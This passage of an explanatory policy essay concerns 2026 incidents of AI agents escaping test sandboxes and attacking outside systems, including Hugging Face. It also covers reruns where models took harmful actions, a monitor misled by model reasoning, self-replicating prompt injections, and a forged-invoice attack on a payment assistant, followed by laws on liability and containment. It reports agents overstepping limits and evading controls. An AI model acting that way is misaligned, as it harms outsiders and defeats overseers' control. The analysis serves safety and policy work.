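The agents needed the internet only to download tools, but the testers gave them access to nearly all of it. AISI had judged this acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped every run within about an hour. Anthropic reported in October that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. The institute is also adding monitoring that can block an action while a test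 is running.

### Poor engineering or a deeper problem

The cases involve different failures, and people disagree about what they imply for containment.

| Case | Did testers intend internet access? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Network limits, separation between agents, and the response to alarms |
| Anthropic, Google and Meta | No | The setup, which left a connection open |
| AISI | Yes | No sandbox failed; the testers relied on the models' restraint |

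In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. On this view, better engineering would solve most of the problem. Testers would check every connection before starting, state which systems an agent may attack, and watch the test as it runs.

In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation, saying that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and added evidence that the environment was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it encountered signs that the attack was unauthorized. An internal model that had stopped by itself in the original incident continued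 in most of the reruns.

Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 case. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. One type of monitor missed the original incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated too.

Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The new findings are consistent with this. The reruns are evidence that Mythos 5 was too willing to attack real systems, but isolation would have kept it from reaching them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* therefore attributes the incidents to both the company's operational security and the model's behavior.

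In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a broader doubt about containment. He observes that the package service was the only way out OpenAI had allowed its agents, and that they used it both to communicate and to reach the internet. Outside researchers have continued to find traces of agent activity on public websites. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, which are texts that make an agent copy them to other agents, though nobody has yet seen one spread outside a test.

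A sandbox around each agent does little against a text like that if the agents are allowed to write to one another. How far it spreads depends on R, the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes it on successfully:

R = k × a

Here k is the number of agents that read what an affected agent writes, and a is the share of those readers that pass the text on. Suppose many companies use bill-paying assistants, and each assistant writes to 40 others. If 1% of readers pass the text on, R is 0.4, and the spread ends after affecting fewer than two assistants on average. If 5% do, R is 2, and the number of newly affected assistants at first doubles each round. Better training would lower a. Limiting which agents an assistant may write to would lower k. A stronger sandbox that still delivered all the messages would lower neither k nor a.

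If poor engineering is the main problem, carefully sealed environments should contain agents even as models improve. If shared channels are the deeper problem, agents should keep finding ways out of environments that have passed inspection. Green reports that in late September, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after catching an agent contacting an outside chatbot. The contact would count strongly against the engineering explanation if the environment already had the controls introduced after July, but much less if it did not have them yet.

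Researchers could test the two explanations more directly by giving the same agents the same tasks on two versions of a sealed network, one with a shared service that every agent can write to and one with a separate copy for each agent. If far more agents crossed their limits in the shared version, stronger individual sandboxes would not be enough. Repeating both versions without the impossible tasks would show how much those tasks contribute to the crossings. The experiment would need a great many runs, because even if no agent escaped in 3,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or about 20 escapes among 20,000 agents. If those agents shared a message board, one agent's escape might enable all the others to escape.

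Knowing where the behavior comes from would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR proposed that outside investigators examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether a developer's countermeasures address its cause. Developers could remove a few badly designed training tasks if those were the cause, but if agents learn to probe their limits from many kinds of difficult task, boundaries will have to withstand frequent attempts to cross them.

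So far, the engineering explanation fits most of the cases. At Anthropic, Google and Meta, the agents used connections that should have been closed, and AISI's agents used one that was open on purpose, so none of these cases tested a sealed sandbox. The explanation fits OpenAI's case less well because those agents defeated working controls, though staff also missed several chances to stop them. Better sealing would only partly solve the problem for the bill-paying assistant, which needs a mailbox that strangers can write to.

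### Choosing how open to be

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They call such a market impermeable if it is sealed off from the human economy, and permeable if the two can affect each other. A price crash in a permeable market could hurt people who had never used an agent. The researchers expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to develop unless people deliberately design something else.

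The idea is also useful for a single agent. A company can choose a different degree of openness for each thing that crosses the boundary:

| What crosses the boundary | More permeable | Less permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Anyone can email the assistant | Suppliers fill in fixed fields on a form |
| Outgoing messages | The assistant can write to any address | It can write only to listed suppliers |
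| Money | The bank sends payments at once | The bank holds payments to new accounts for a day |
| Software | The assistant installs programs through a service it shares with other agents | It has its own read-only copy of approved programs |

Lower permeability has drawbacks. A form with fixed fields has no room for a supplier's explanation of an unusual charge, and holding a payment for a day may make it late. Sealed tests are also less realistic. An assistant that has handled only simulated suppliers may behave differently with real ones, especially if it can detect the simulation.

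The company also has to check how open a setting actually is, because Anthropic's exercises were open even though the instructions described them as sealed. Before connecting the assistant to anything valuable, an engineer could try to reach forbidden destinations from inside its sandbox and try to leave a message where another agent could read it. The engineer should repeat these checks after every change to the network or the model. The company could then open one channel at a time, for example by accepting emailed invoices from ten known suppliers for a month before letting strangers write to the assistant.

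## Who must set the limits and who answers when they fail

Suppose the company does let strangers write to the bill-paying assistant. A criminal takes over a real supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice for $4,900 with new bank details. The assistant updates the supplier's record and pays. By the time the supplier asks for its money a month later, the criminal has emptied the account.

Several parties could have prevented this payment. The developer trained a model that treated the email as genuine. The vendor that built the assistant let one program both edit supplier records and send payments. The company connected the program to its bank account, and the manager told it to pay without asking. The bank immediately sent the money to a new account, and the supplier lost control of its mailbox.

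### Where the loss falls

In the US, the company would probably bear the loss at first. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business payments that the states have adopted, generally makes a business responsible for payments it authorized. The business is also generally responsible for payments its bank accepted in good faith after following a commercially reasonable security procedure. The company would find it hard to blame the bank, because the assistant used a valid login the company had given it.

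The company might also still owe the supplier $4,900. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford*, a US case from 2018, one car dealer bought 20 vehicles from another and wired about $736,000 to a hacker who had gotten into the seller's email. The trial court ordered the buyer to pay again. An appeals court sent the case back to examine more closely whether each dealer had taken reasonable care. A company whose assistant can change bank details without anyone calling the supplier would have a weak argument that it had taken reasonable care.

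Their contracts largely determine whether the company can recover anything from the vendor, or the vendor from the developer. If the vendor's terms cap its liability at a year's fees of $3,000, the company loses at least $1,900 even if the vendor was entirely at fault. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises companies to settle these obligations in the contract and to reconsider using the agent if the gaps exceed the risk they can tolerate. Large suppliers also divide responsibility internally. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes two new chapters in its internal AI standard that separate the duties of a developer from those of a deployer, the organization that uses the system.

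An outsider has no contract to rely on. If the criminal had instead tricked the assistant into sending harmful files to 50 other suppliers, each supplier would have to find out where the files came from and prove that someone was at fault.

### Disclosure laws for large developers

Governments have begun to write rules for agents and the models inside them, but few of these rules require anyone to limit what an agent can do.

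| Instrument | Who it is aimed at | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Requires disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Requires disclosure | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Requires disclosure and, from 2028, independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
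| EU AI Act | Makers and deployers of high-risk systems, and makers of general models | Requires some safeguards as well as disclosure | Partly in force |
| Singapore's agent framework | Organizations that deploy agents | Recommends limits on action | Voluntary |
| US work on agent identity | Organizations that deploy agents | Explores standards for identity and permissions | Collecting comments |
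| California's suit against OpenAI | One developer | Assigns blame afterward and seeks court-ordered changes | Filed in November 2026 |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft's own models | Describes how a model should behave | Draft |

SB 53 requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It does not prescribe a sandbox or a spending limit. A developer that promises isolated tests in its framework can break the law by failing to isolate them, but one that promises less has less to comply with. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) covers a February allegation, disputed by OpenAI, that the company had violated the new law.

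The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most such incidents involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, but the term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The $4,900 payment falls far short of all of these. Even the July attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so it might count only because of how the agents evaded their controls.

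New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that the state had opened registration for developers. A short deadline helps outsiders only if the developer notices the incident. OpenAI, for example, did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

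Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could look for the open connection that a published framework omits. But the first audits are due in 2028, and the company would not learn from any of the three laws how often the model treats a forged invoice as genuine, which is what it most needs to know about the assistant.

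### The EU's duties on oversight and cybersecurity

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring limits. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, ignore its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 15 requires the system to withstand outsiders' attempts to change its behavior by exploiting its weaknesses. Such attempts would plausibly include prompt injection. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system and must keep its logs for at least six months.

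These duties cover only high-risk uses, such as hiring and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Paying a company's suppliers, as the bill-paying assistant does, is not on the list. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of the duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, which would matter to a bank that uses an agent to screen loan applicants.

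Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The cybersecurity duty mainly concerns outside attackers, but containment also requires preventing the model from acting outside its sandbox. A developer could guard its model perfectly against theft and still run it in a sandbox with an open connection. The broader duty to reduce systemic risk might cover that mistake, but it leaves the choice of measures largely to the developer.

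### Guidance on permissions

Singapore's framework for agentic AI gives the most detailed advice on permissions, but it has no legal force of its own. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January, and a revised version followed in May with feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

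In its framework, IMDA recommends applying least privilege, preferring access controls to written instructions, and giving an agent no more authority than its user has. People should approve irreversible actions such as payments, and the system should refuse an action if nobody is available to approve it. Like Caputo, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they respond.

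In one of the framework's case studies, the company Dayos uses an agent to handle internal requests for technical help. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not touch the remaining 10%. The bill-paying company could sort its work the same way. Its assistant might pay regular suppliers by itself, ask before paying a new account, and have no access to the settings that determine who may pay.

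In another case study, the data privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which records the agent may use and the maximum amount it may transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay in a protected part of the hardware, which checks every action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The agent sees only reference numbers, so a hostile message cannot make it reveal salaries. This is a good model for the assistant, although the case study comes from Terminal 3, which sells such technology, and includes no results from attacks on the system.

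US work on the same subject is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to show how companies can identify agents, grant them permissions and connect their actions to a responsible person. Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked industry, among other questions, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal received more than 600 formal responses.

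In mid-November, NCCoE was still describing a potential project and asking for comments on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use in place of "AI".) NIST has warned that many of the weaknesses in how companies manage agents have troubled identity systems for decades. In October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

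Better identity records would help mostly after a wrong payment, when the company could use them to establish whether the manager, another employee or nobody had authorized the assistant to change bank details. The first phase of the project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so that phase would not help the assistant decide whether to trust another company's agent.

Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have also responded to the year's incidents with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. They include checking and strengthening containment before restarting agents, and notifying the government and anyone affected. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after erasing a message board that its leaders did not know existed, so a serious check at that point might have prevented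 the attack.

The agencies' definition of a control incident covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. It could be a control incident if the assistant finds and uses the finance director's login on its own. The definition excludes a $4,900 payment that the assistant makes because a criminal emailed it instructions, though the company loses the same amount whether or not an attacker directed the payment. A company that built its reporting around this definition would need a separate process for fraud.

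### California's case against OpenAI

Because there are so few binding limits, courts have to decide many questions of responsibility after the harm. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. A public nuisance is a harm or danger to the community, such as polluted water, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove it.

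Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing them. It then allegedly ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws, without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Bonta also alleges deception, because OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

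Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, without requiring it to predict each step, so OpenAI might be liable even if nobody foresaw agents attacking Hugging Face in particular. Opacity is a poor excuse under this test, because a developer that cannot tell what a system with strong hacking skills will do has more reason to expect trouble outside the sandbox. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were unreasonable given what OpenAI knew at the time, and the alarms its staff saw in May and June will probably be important evidence.

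OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He added that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta support his point about OpenAI being singled out. But if every lab had recognized the problem, it is harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The improvements since July also matter more to what a judge should order now than to whether OpenAI was careful enough before.

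The California Attorney General says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details of all the incidents. Without those details, the incidents could range from an agent opening a forbidden file to another attack on a stranger. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that has also asked for more information.

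Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up profits from the practices he considers unsafe. If he wins, a suit about past conduct could produce enforceable limits on future tests, though only for OpenAI at first. The case also gives companies a reason to be careful about what they publish, because a developer that describes its sandbox under a disclosure law may later have to defend that description in court.

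### A code addressed to the model

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal summarized in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under it, a model must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around a rule.

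Suppose the company's payment software blocks a payment to a supplier who is not on the approved list. An assistant that followed the code would report the unpaid bill instead of looking for another way to pay it, such as entering the company's credit card on the supplier's website. This disposition is useful because many of OpenAI's agents turned to forbidden methods when their tasks had no solution.

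But the code does not block anything. If training instills the rule imperfectly, or a persuasive email convinces the assistant that the rule does not apply, the assistant can still charge the credit card. The code would not have stopped the $4,900 payment either, because the assistant believed it was paying a real supplier and saw no rule to work around. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October, Nadella advised keeping controls outside the model, which suggests that Microsoft does not expect a code to be enough.

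### Mandates and liability

A government that wants tighter boundaries can require specific technical limits, or it can make developers and the companies using their systems liable for the harm that loose boundaries cause. With liability, the regulator does not need to understand every company's setup. The developer has the test results and internal incident reports, and the company knows which accounts it has connected to the assistant, so each knows more than a regulator writing a rule for every bill-paying assistant would. Expecting to pay for mistakes gives both a reason to act on what they know.

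Lack of information also weakens liability, because the victim has to prove what happened and the defendant often holds the logs. Bonta complained about missing details even though his state government has subpoena powers, and a small supplier would have more trouble getting such details. Mandatory logs and incident reports therefore make liability more effective, even though they do not limit an agent directly.

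Liability deters less when the person responsible cannot pay. Let B be what a broad permission earns the company in a year, p the yearly chance that it harms outsiders, H the size of that harm, d the chance that the victims sue successfully, and W everything the company could pay. If the company considers only its own money, it will grant the permission when:

B > p · d · min(H, W)

When everyone's losses are counted, the permission is worthwhile only if its benefit (B) exceeds the probability of harm (p) times the size of that harm (H), or B > p · H. Suppose unrestricted email and web access saves the company $60,000 a year in staff time but carries a 1% chance each year of doing $20 million of damage to others. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, which is more than the savings. But if the company is worth $5 million, it can't pay more than that, and if victims win half the time, it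 expects to pay only $25,000 a year, so it keeps the access.

Compulsory insurance would give the company a reason to narrow the assistant's access, because a policy that covered the full $20 million would cost at least $100,000 a year at the same success rate. Making the developer share liability would also help, since a large developer can pay far more, but the developer might then charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones.

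A mandate works even if the company has no money and the victims never learn who harmed them. Its main weakness is that it treats different companies alike. If another company runs the same assistant with so little exposure that the yearly chance of harm is 0.01%, a ban on unrestricted access would cost that company $60,000 in staff time each year to prevent $2,000 in expected damage.

Mandates can also become outdated. In early 2025, a rule that a person must approve every command might have seemed prudent. By August 2026, an automated reviewer had caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment. A law requiring human approval could have locked in the weaker check. Singapore revised its guidance after four months, which is much harder to do with a statute. A duty of reasonable care changes automatically as better safeguards become common, but a developer may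 wait years for a court to decide what that duty required.

Rules about what an agent must be unable to do should last longer than rules about how to prevent it. For example, the rule "An agent that makes payments must not be able to raise its own spending limit" would have made sense on a time-sharing computer in 1975, and it applies however capable the model is and whichever sandbox is used. An inspector can test compliance by trying to raise the limit from the agent's account.

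Broad permissions also benefit the people who grant them more than the people they endanger. The vendor can sell a more capable product and the manager spends less time on bills, but a stranger whose website the assistant damages gains nothing. A court order to give up profits, like the one Bonta wants, would reduce B directly. It could deter a developer even where victims are hard to identify, if the court can work out which profits came from the unsafe practice.

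Most of the loss from the $4,900 payment falls on the company that chose the permissions, so it already has good reason to require a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. Liability is probably enough in that case. The case for a mandate is stronger where an agent can damage strangers' systems, because the harm can exceed what the operator can pay and the victims had no say in the permissions. A legal minimum for those agents could include tested network limits, spending and access limits that the agent cannot change, and a way for people outside the company to have it stopped.
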